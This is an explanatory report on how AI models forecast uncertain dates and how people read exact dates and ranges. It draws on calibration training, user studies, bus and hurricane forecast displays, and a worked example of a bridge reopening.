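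AlphaBet, from October 2026, trains a model to search for evidence as well as to state probabilities, and asks it about each event on several dates before the outcome. This improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions, on a scale where 2 is the worst score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model with OpenForecaster's method, it scored 0.765, worse than before training, although it improved on a second set of questions. They suggest this was partly because it searched less. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on questions that are still open, and rewards the model once the outcome is known.

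None of this guarantees calibrated forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that such a reward provides the right incentive, but developers must still check the result on new data. It is also unclear whether training works better than correcting the forecasts afterwards. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge an ordinary model's answers, and its calibration error on general-knowledge questions was 0.07, not much worse than the 0.03 achieved by training with the reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison of the two approaches using the same data, model and computing power.

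### Training on ranges

Rewards for a single answer don't suit dates very well. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, "July 2027" has an expected reward of about 0.004 and "2027 or 2028" about 0.66, so a model that can choose how precise to be will learn to give vague dates. If the question demands a month, the model will learn to answer "July 2027, 6%", which is honest about the uncertainty but doesn't give a range. Chandak and colleagues left numerical answers out of their generated training questions.

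Rewards based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suit date prediction better because they give credit for being close. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) used one to train GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much a change would speed up a program. The model spread its probability over eight ordered ranges, and the reward penalized probability near the correct range less than probability far from it. A developer could use months or years as the ranges instead. *QuantSightBench* suggests using its own interval score as a reward.

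*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) also uses the CRPS, and its methods cover numbers known only to be above some limit. When training a model to predict reopening dates, developers could then include bridges that are still closed instead of leaving out the longest repairs.

### Reading the spread inside the model

Running a model dozens of times to see its spread is slow. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found a faster way to estimate it. They gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, many series of numbers and had it predict the next number in each series 100 times. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the quantiles of those answers from the model's internal activity before it had written anything.

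The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's answers. This figure measures how well the probe predicts the model's answers, not how well it predicts actual outcomes. If a model would answer "July 2027" 99 times out of 100, a perfect probe will give a very narrow range around July 2027, however uncertain the repair date is. Such a probe saves computing time but doesn't correct the model's overconfidence. Sarfati and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probes on whether the answers turned out to be right.

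Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial chatbots, and each model needs its own probe. Probes don't always stay accurate on new kinds of data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained their probe only on artificial series and tested it on real series, its 90% ranges contained 67.7% of the model's answers.

### Stepping back to a coarser answer

Sometimes a reader wants a short answer and has no use for three quantiles. The model can then start with a day and move to coarser units until the answer is reliable enough. For the bridge, without a chance of "never", the steps look like this:

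| Answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2027 | 0.2% |
| July 2027 | 6% |
| Summer 2027 | 17% |
| 2027 | 50% |
| 2027 or 2028 | 81% |
| By the end of 2029 | 91% |

A reader who wants to be right 90% of the time should get the last answer, and one who accepts 80% can get "2027 or 2028".

In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva published GRANOLA QA, a set of factual questions that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. They also proposed drawing several answers from a model and combining them into one that includes only the detail they agree on. If the answers name different days in the same year, the combined answer is the year. Like any method based on agreement, this fails when a model always repeats the same wrong day, because the combined answer will also be that day.

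Conformal methods use past outcomes to decide how precise a model's dates should be. For each of 19 past questions, the user counts how many times the model's answer had to be widened, from day to month to year to decade, before it was true. If the 18th smallest count is two, the model should answer new questions with a year, and about 90% of those answers should be right. But the model would then give only a year even for an eclipse. In a better version, the model states its confidence at each step, and the user works out from the past questions how much confidence is enough. The model can then give an exact day for the eclipse and a range of a year or more for the bridge, provided that it is more confident about the eclipse.

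## What people infer from exact dates and from ranges

A well-calibrated date range helps little if readers misunderstand it or trust a single exact date more. Experiments on AI answers have mostly tested reactions to doubt expressed in words, and they used factual questions rather than forecasts. Experiments on exact numbers and ranges have mostly used human advisers or simple statistical models, so their results may not fully apply to chatbots.

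### How people judge an AI's answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 301 native English speakers in the United States each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. They read the model's response to each question and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

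Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had higher confidence in the right one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were most confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), less confident in those with short ones (34 words), and least confident in those with none. The extra text didn't help people pick out the right answers. A long explanation of "July 2027" would probably make the month more convincing but no more likely to be right.

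People were least confident in the model's answer after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough to improve on the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Someone planning around a closed bridge can make better use of a warning that the reopening date is uncertain, because they can allow for a delay without finding a better date.

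### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether expressions of doubt stop people from accepting wrong answers. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw real answers from Microsoft's AI search engine, Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt. The researchers chose those answers at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

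| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

The phrase "I'm not sure, but" significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their overall accuracy. "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong. People who saw "I'm not sure" still got fewer than half of those right, while people without the AI got almost two-thirds right.

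Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. But hedges on correct answers lowered people's accuracy. In the "It's not clear" group, people were right 94.8% of the time when the AI gave a correct answer without a hedge and 83.1% of the time when it gave one with a hedge. A model that hedges as much about the date of an eclipse as about the date of a bridge repair would similarly make people doubt a date they could safely rely on.

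Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Readers also interpret "very confident" in widely different ways, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which compares percentages, labels and phrases for conveying a chatbot's confidence. Percentages are more exact, but the paper notes that people can find them hard to interpret and act on. In a long answer about the bridge, an opening "I'm not certain" could refer to the date, the cost or the cause of the closure. *U-Lens* (2026) studies how software can help users find the uncertain parts of a long reply and decide what to do about them.

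### Exact numbers as a sign of competence

Experiments with human advisers suggest that people trust exact numbers more than round ones. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed people answers to geography questions, some exact ("2,611 miles") and some rounded ("2,600 miles"). People judged those who gave exact answers to be more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of products in a game. They saw audience members' suggestions, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise estimates.

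According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the idea behind the study is that people who communicate online can't see a smile or a shrug, so they may judge how confident a source is by the form of the numbers it gives. The same is true of people who use chatbots.

It is often reasonable to guess that a person who gives a more precise answer is more likely to be accurate. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that the number of significant figures gave information beyond people's stated confidence. Sah (2013) notes that in studies where advisers' confidence was their own rather than set by the experimenters, it often went with accuracy, so treating it as a sign of expertise may have been rational. The guess is much less safe with a language model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave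 three exact but different birthdays for Kalai.

According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), people usually rely more on a more precise statement, but precision stops influencing them when they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. Users who learn that chatbots often give exact dates without evidence might therefore stop treating exactness as a sign of reliability, though nobody seems to have tested this with dates.

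In two experiments on phrases such as "forty-nine minutes" and "around fifty minutes", *Context, precision, and social perception* found that people's impression of a speaker depended on the context as well as on the number. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively rate a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one, but that this difference disappeared when the situation was very certain. Reflective readers might therefore distrust "14 July 2027" for the bridge but accept an exact day for an eclipse.

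### Advice that comes with a range

These experiments compared one single number with another. They don't show that people prefer a single number to a range.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated it or chose between two advisers. Participants liked confident advisers better than those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

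The same researchers later measured whether people follow advice that includes a range. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 people in 12 studies predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, and earned money for accuracy. They then saw a best guess, usually from a statistical model. For an American football game, half might read that the model's best prediction was 45 total points, while the other half would also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

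In the sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's guess over their own when it came with a range. One study measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

For example, someone might expect the bridge to be closed for 20 months. If they read a forecast of 12 months and change their guess to 18, they have given the forecast a weight of 0.25. In that study, adding a range raised the weight by 0.03 to 0.04.

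These effects are small, and only five of the ten sports studies found a significant one. But they are good evidence that adding a range to a best guess doesn't discourage people from following it. Ranges had much the same effect when the researchers replaced good predictions with randomized ones, so a chatbot's date range could make an inaccurate date more persuasive. Following the good predictions helped participants because they were more accurate than participants' own guesses, but people given randomized predictions would have done better to rely on their own.

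People's trust in a forecast may also depend on how much uncertainty it includes. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe and colleagues tested forecasts of sea-level rise on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults (Stanford News, 2019). Adding a best and a worst case to the most likely figure increased trust in the scientists. The increase disappeared when participants were also told that the full effects were impossible to know because storm surges are unpredictable.

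People could react the same way to a forecast for the bridge that includes a chance the repair will never finish. The forecast should still include that chance, because even a small one makes the 90% quantile months later.

### When a wider range seems less certain

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, found that many people misjudge which of two ranges is more likely to be right. In five experiments, 923 students and online workers from Britain, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from two teams of climate scientists. One team might predict a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. The second range lies inside the first, so the wide forecast is right whenever the narrow one is.

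When asked which forecast "conveys more certainty", most people chose the narrow one, which is reasonable because a narrow range suggests that the forecaster knows more. But when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, and 25% chose the narrow one.

In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo. The students still found it slightly more natural to link wide ranges with uncertainty. The difference averaged 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and better numerical skills didn't reduce it.

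None of these forecasts came with a probability. In a 2018 study that Løhre and colleagues cite, most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow range with 50%. This is a strong reason for a model to state the probability it assigns to its window. If it doesn't, many readers may think that the 50% window for the bridge, "August 2027 to September 2028", is a safer forecast than the 90% window, "April 2027 to September 2030".

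People also seem to trust forecasters less when they widen a range. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015), people trusted an expert whose revised range was narrower than the original more than one whose revised range was wider. But if inspectors find cracks in the bridge's foundations, a good forecaster may have to give a later and wider range, and could lose some readers' trust by doing so.

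### Misreading the bridge's window

Suppose a reader learns that the 90% window for the bridge's opening runs from April 2027 to September 2030, and takes September 2030 as the latest possible opening date. The window leaves a 5% chance that the bridge will still be closed after that. If it is, there is an even chance that it stays closed until at least October 2031. This reader wouldn't see the risk a company takes by signing a contract that depends on the bridge being open in 2031.

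Another reader might treat every month in the window as equally likely. The middle of the window is the end of 2028, so this reader would expect a 50% chance of a reopening by then, but the correct figure is 81%. The chance that the reopening happens in July 2027 is about 6%, compared with only about 0.3% for August 2030. Readers can't see this difference from the window unless the answer also includes the median or another quantile.

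A third reader might not realize that the window expresses uncertainty and might read it as the repair schedule, with work starting in April 2027 and ending in September 2030. Susan Joslyn and colleagues, who study how people read weather forecasts, call this a deterministic construal error, because the reader mistakes information about uncertainty for a plain prediction. A bus company that made this error would budget for detours until September 2030, though the bridge has an even chance of being open by January 2028.

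The first two readers know that they are looking at a forecast, and stating the 90% might warn them that dates outside the window are possible. The third reader's misunderstanding is more basic, and they might take "90%" to mean that the work will be 90% complete by September 2030. It is unknown how often people misread a chatbot's window in each of these ways.

### Do users demand false precision?

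A developer could defend bare dates by arguing that people want them, and there is some evidence for this. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2020) found that consumers preferred an investment, and put more money into it, when its growth was described with a single figure rather than a range. The preference was stronger when the range was wide or included a possible loss, and it persisted when people knew that performance varied. Some of this preference may have been sensible, since a possible loss is a good reason to invest less.

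But people can prefer a narrow answer without wanting a falsely precise one. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) ran three experiments on how investors judge earnings forecasts. The investors liked slightly imprecise forecasts best, and liked them less as the ranges grew wider. Du and colleagues conclude that investors want a forecast to be as precise as the evidence allows, and no more. But investors may have some idea of how predictable a company's earnings are. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar repair can't easily judge whether a month is too precise, so they may accept "July 2027" without wanting false precision.

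In *When Certainty Backfires* (Batteux, Khon and colleagues, 2025), consumers also trusted an investment firm less, and were less loyal to it, after an inaccurate exact forecast than after an inaccurate range. The result largely held with similar forecasts a week later, which suggests that the first miss hadn't made people suspicious of exact forecasts in general. In the 2020 study, however, the preference for single figures faded once people had seen growth differ from what they expected. Neither kind of correction is likely to work well for a chatbot's date, because the bridge may reopen years after the conversation, when the user has forgotten the forecast or moved to another model.

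Wording that helps people can also make them like a system less. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw "I'm not sure, but" gave more correct answers than those who saw no doubt, but were less willing to use the system again (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A developer who relied on such ratings could remove a warning that helped people answer correctly. Ranges may avoid some of this problem, because people seem to dislike an adviser who sounds unsure more than one who confidently gives a range.

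Someone who asks for a date may need a probability instead. A commuter who asks when the bridge will reopen might only want to know whether to buy a train pass for 2028. The most useful figure for that decision is the chance that the bridge will still be closed at the start of that year, which is 50%. Neither "July 2027" alone nor a range without a median gives that chance.

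## How to show and read a range of dates

A range of dates helps most when readers can use it to work out the one probability their decision depends on. Bus riders and people reading weather forecasts have to act soon after they see a prediction, and researchers have tested ways of showing ranges to both groups.

### Dots for a bus

A phone app that shows a bus as ten minutes away gives a point forecast, like a chatbot that answers "July 2027". Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), surveyed 172 users of one such app, OneBusAway. Users commonly complained that they had relied on the predicted time to do something else first, and the bus had then come early.

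A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes. To draw one with 20 dots, the software cuts the predictive distribution into 20 slices of 5% each, puts a dot at the middle of each slice, and stacks dots that are close together. Readers can then count dots instead of judging areas under a curve. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, an interactive version, a rider who is willing to miss 2 buses in 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the second dot marks.

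Kay and colleagues showed several displays of predicted bus arrival times to 541 people, most of whom already used the bus-arrival app, and asked them to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. When the right answer was 50%, estimates from a plot with 20 dots had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for a smooth curve. A plot with 100 dots did no better than the curve, perhaps because few people will count that many. People rated the look of the curve 66 out of 100, compared with 43 for the 20 dots.

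People can read a probability correctly and still make a bad decision. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions directly in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They paid 408 people to make 40 choices each about when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, people earned coins for each minute spent watching television at home or having brunch with friends, and lost coins for each minute spent waiting at the stop. After each choice, they learned when the bus had come.

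By the last round, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. Their average was 5 percentage points higher than that of people who saw a single arrival time, and their choices were more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus was still to come at each minute did nearly as well. A bar marking the 50% and 95% intervals was among the weaker displays.

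Some people instead got a sentence that gave the most likely arrival time and a second time, with the chance that the bus would come at that second time or later. When that chance was 60% or 99%, the sentence worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but at 85% it was little better than no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single quantile suits some costs and not others, and that people may see little difference between 85% and 99%. Similarly, if a model gives only the 90% date for the bridge, that date is right for some planners and much too late for others.

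These riders also had 40 chances to learn from their mistakes. Someone who asks about a bridge decides once and may wait years for the outcome, so dots could help less. Five people in the 2016 study didn't want the information at all, because they feared having to take responsibility for a wrong decision when they could otherwise "just blame the app".

The position of the single date matters too. Kay and colleagues rejected a design that put the predicted time at the edge of the screen, because it let users ignore the distribution. They moved the time onto the distribution instead. A chatbot that opens with "July 2027" in bold and gives the range three paragraphs later also lets users ignore the range.

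### Weather forecasts and hurricane cones

For a simple range, a sentence can work better than a picture. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, gave people temperature forecasts with an 80% interval, either drawn as a bracket or written out. A later review from the same laboratory, *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), reports that 36% of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the day's high and the bottom for the night's low, even though a key explained each number.

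People still made the error when the researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a key inside the forecast or a plain "plus or minus" figure. When the researchers replaced the picture with words, 94% identified the temperatures correctly. This is encouraging for the use of ranges in chatbots' answers, which are mostly text. But the bracket was easy to mistake for something people expect in a weather forecast, and other pictures may not have that problem.

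People who saw the intervals in either form made better decisions about issuing freeze warnings than people who saw a single temperature. They also expected a narrower range of temperatures, so the people who saw a single temperature had overestimated the uncertainty. But readers given a single date for a bridge repair have much less experience to draw on than they do with weather, and could overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.

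The best-known range that people misread is probably the hurricane cone, the white funnel on American storm maps. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) explains that, for each future time, forecasters centre a circle on the storm's predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors from the previous five years. They join the circles to form the cone, which widens because errors grow the further ahead they forecast. The storm's centre should therefore be outside the circle about a third of the time.

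Many readers don't know this. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,847 Florida residents for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic*, and 48% thought the cone showed every path the storm's centre could take. Only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions about the cone correctly, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. The sample was younger and better educated than Florida as a whole, but education didn't seem to help. The problem was already evident in 2007, when Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues examined 962 public comments on the graphic for *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* and urged forecasters to test such pictures before publishing them.

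In 2026 the Center also issued an experimental cone that uses 90% instead of two-thirds and treats errors in the storm's forecast speed and direction separately. This may make the "every path" reading less harmful, since fewer storms will leave the cone, but it doesn't correct that misreading.

*UncertaintyVis* (2026) tested software that turns uncertain statements in a text into charts. Three-quarters of participants rated their preference for the charts at 6 or 7 out of 7, though their answers were about as accurate without them. One participant complained about text that mixed "one in ten" with percentages, which suggests using one kind of number throughout an answer. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) found moderate evidence that blurring a forecast interval to show the forecaster's confidence changed people's decisions. This doesn't show that people understood the blur, and blurring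 the ends of the temperature bracket didn't help.

### The bridge forecast in four forms

A model with the right distribution for the bridge could present it in at least four ways. The shortest is a single date:

"The bridge should reopen around January 2028."

This is easy to remember and to put in a calendar, but it hides the spread.

A 90% window gives the spread:

"There is a 90% chance that the bridge will reopen between April 2027 and September 2030."

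The window shows that nobody should rely on a particular month, but it doesn't show which dates inside it are most likely or how long after it the event could happen.

A table of chances lets readers look up the deadline they care about:

| Date | Chance that the bridge is open |
|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 19% |
| End of December 2027 | 50% |
| End of June 2028 | 69% |
| End of December 2028 | 81% |
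| End of June 2029 | 87% |
| End of December 2030 | 96% |

A company whose lease ends in December 2028 needs only the fourth row. The table is less convenient for finding the chance of a reopening between two dates, because the reader has to subtract one row from another. The most likely time is also hard to see.

The same forecast as 20 equally likely dots, grouped by half-year, looks like this:

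| Period | Reopening dates |
|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | ● ● ● ● |
| July–December 2027 | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| January–June 2028 | ● ● ● ● |
| July–December 2028 | ● ● |
| January–June 2029 | ● |
| July–December 2029 | ● |
| January–June 2030 | ● |
| July–December 2030 | |
| January–June 2031 | |
| July–December 2031 | ● |

Most of the dots fall in the first 18 months and a few fall much later, which makes the lopsided shape easy to see. Three dots fall in summer 2027, one each in June, July and August, so a reader can estimate the chance of reopening that summer at 3 in 20, or 15%. The exact figure is 17%. The dots are too coarse to show chances smaller than about 1 in 20. For example, there is a 2.5% chance of reopening after the last dot, in October 2031.

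Dots can also show the chance that the bridge never reopens, which a window of dates has no obvious way to show. If that chance is 5%, one of the 20 dots goes in a row labelled "never" and the other 19 show dates.

For most questions in a chat, it is probably best to give the median and the 90% window in a sentence, then add a short table if the reader has a decision to make. The sentence avoids the risk of a misread chart, and the table lets readers with different stakes use different rows. This is a judgment based on studies of buses and weather, none of which tested dates years away.

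### Choosing one date to plan for

As noted earlier, the best single date to plan for depends on the costs of being too early and too late.

Suppose a company rents a ferry while the bridge is closed and must choose the last day of the rental now. If the rental ends before the bridge reopens, each month of the gap costs the company £40,000 more than the ferry would have. If the rental runs on after the bridge reopens, each wasted month costs £10,000. Planning for too early a date is therefore four times as costly as planning for too late a date. The rule is:

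quantile to plan for = cost of too early ÷ (cost of too early + cost of too late)

Here that is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. The 80% quantile for the bridge is in mid-December 2028.

The rule works because it compares what the company could save and lose by extending the rental one day. If the bridge is still closed that day, the company avoids a day of the larger cost, which is four times the cost of the ferry. If the bridge is already open, the company pays for a day of ferry it doesn't need. The extra day is therefore worth it as long as four times the chance that the bridge is still closed is greater than the chance that it is open. The chance that it is still closed falls over time, and the two amounts are equal when that chance reaches 20% and the chance that it is open reaches 80%. After that, each extra day costs more than it saves on average.

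| Rental ends | Expected cost of being wrong |
|---|---|
| Mid-July 2027 | £425,000 |
| January 2028 (median) | £306,000 |
| Mid-December 2028 (80% quantile) | £234,000 |
| September 2030 (end of the 90% window) | £335,000 |

Planning for the end of the window costs more than planning for the median, even though it feels safe. The company would probably pay for more than two years of ferry service it didn't need.

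With 20 dots, the company looks for a date that leaves four dots to its right. The 16th dot falls at the end of October 2028 and the 17th in February 2029, so any date between them is a reasonable choice. The company counts from the right because a late reopening would hurt it more than an early one, whereas bus riders count from the left because they miss a bus that comes early.

The rule assumes that costs grow steadily with time. Suppose the company instead pays one fixed penalty if the bridge is still closed when the rental ends. Then adding a day is worthwhile only if the penalty times the chance that the bridge reopens on that day exceeds the cost of a wasted day times the chance that the bridge is already open. If the company can extend the rental month by month, it can wait for news of the repair before choosing.

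An overconfident forecast will also give the wrong date. A model with the right median but half the correct log standard deviation would put the 80% quantile in late May 2028. The actual chance that the bridge is still closed then is 34%, not 20%. Someone who suspects that a model's ranges are too narrow should plan for a later date than the rule gives, at least when being too early is the worse error.

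### The year in the title of AI 2027

People also publish falsely precise dates, sometimes without meaning to. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human researchers during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its medians were somewhat later. The bridge shows the same pattern, with a most likely month of July 2027 and a median in January 2028. The title *AI 2027* gives only one year, so a reader who saw nothing else could easily take it as a firm prediction.

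The authors' medians have since moved a lot. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his median for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will "likely" arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Naming a milestone, a deadline, a probability and a condition is a good way to state such a forecast. But the rest of the post's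 title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", again gives a year without a probability.

They made the change mainly because of an estimate that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. A single miss is only weak evidence that the distributions were too narrow. The speed-up came earlier than forecast, whereas the larger risk for the bridge is that it will be late.

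### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should not convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. The 2025 versions of the OpenAI Model Spec say OpenAI's models should mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. By that standard, a model should mention uncertainty about the date of a bridge repair to almost anyone planning around it.

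The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This order makes sense for questions of fact, but not for forecasts. If the bridge reopened in July 2027, a confident, lucky guess of "July 2027" would rank above a calibrated range.

The evidence on whether models follow these principles is indirect. *QuantSightBench* found that models' intervals were overconfident, which suggests that models don't fully follow the principles. But it prompted models for ranges, so it didn't measure how often they give a range when someone simply asks for a date, as most people do.

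### Questions to ask about a model's date

The reader first needs to know whether the date is an announced schedule or the model's own inference. If a city has announced a date for a bridge, for example, the reader can open the page and see when the city published it and whether it is about the right bridge. This is better than relying on the model's account of its reasons. No one seems to have tested how reliably models can tell a schedule from an inference.

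The next question is what the early and late dates are and what probabilities go with them. This question has the most evidence, because researchers have tested both how stating a probability affects models' ranges and how ranges affect people's decisions.

Readers should also ask the model how likely it is that the event will never happen. Otherwise, they may treat the late date as a guarantee. There is little evidence on how accurate models' answers to this question are, but even a rough answer shows whether the early and late dates assume that the bridge will reopen.

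Asking the model the same question again in a new conversation takes a minute and can reveal that a date is unsupported. Researchers have tested this method with probabilities, but they haven't shown how well the spread of a model's dates predicts its errors.

The hardest thing to establish about a forecast is what track record supports it. The hurricane cone has a clear record, because its width is based on five years of measured errors. The National Hurricane Center updates the cone each year and made the Atlantic one 4–8% smaller for 2026. A chatbot's date range for a bridge repair has no such record. Good results on other kinds of question are only weak evidence, because skill doesn't always carry over. Alexander reports that about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election. Top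 human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

A record of predictions is also of little use if it leaves out the misses. Harford recounts that Roger Babson, an economic forecaster in the early 20th century, built a reputation by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. Someone who often asks a model for dates can keep a fairer record by writing down each range as soon as the model gives it, and keeping the ones that turn out to be wrong.
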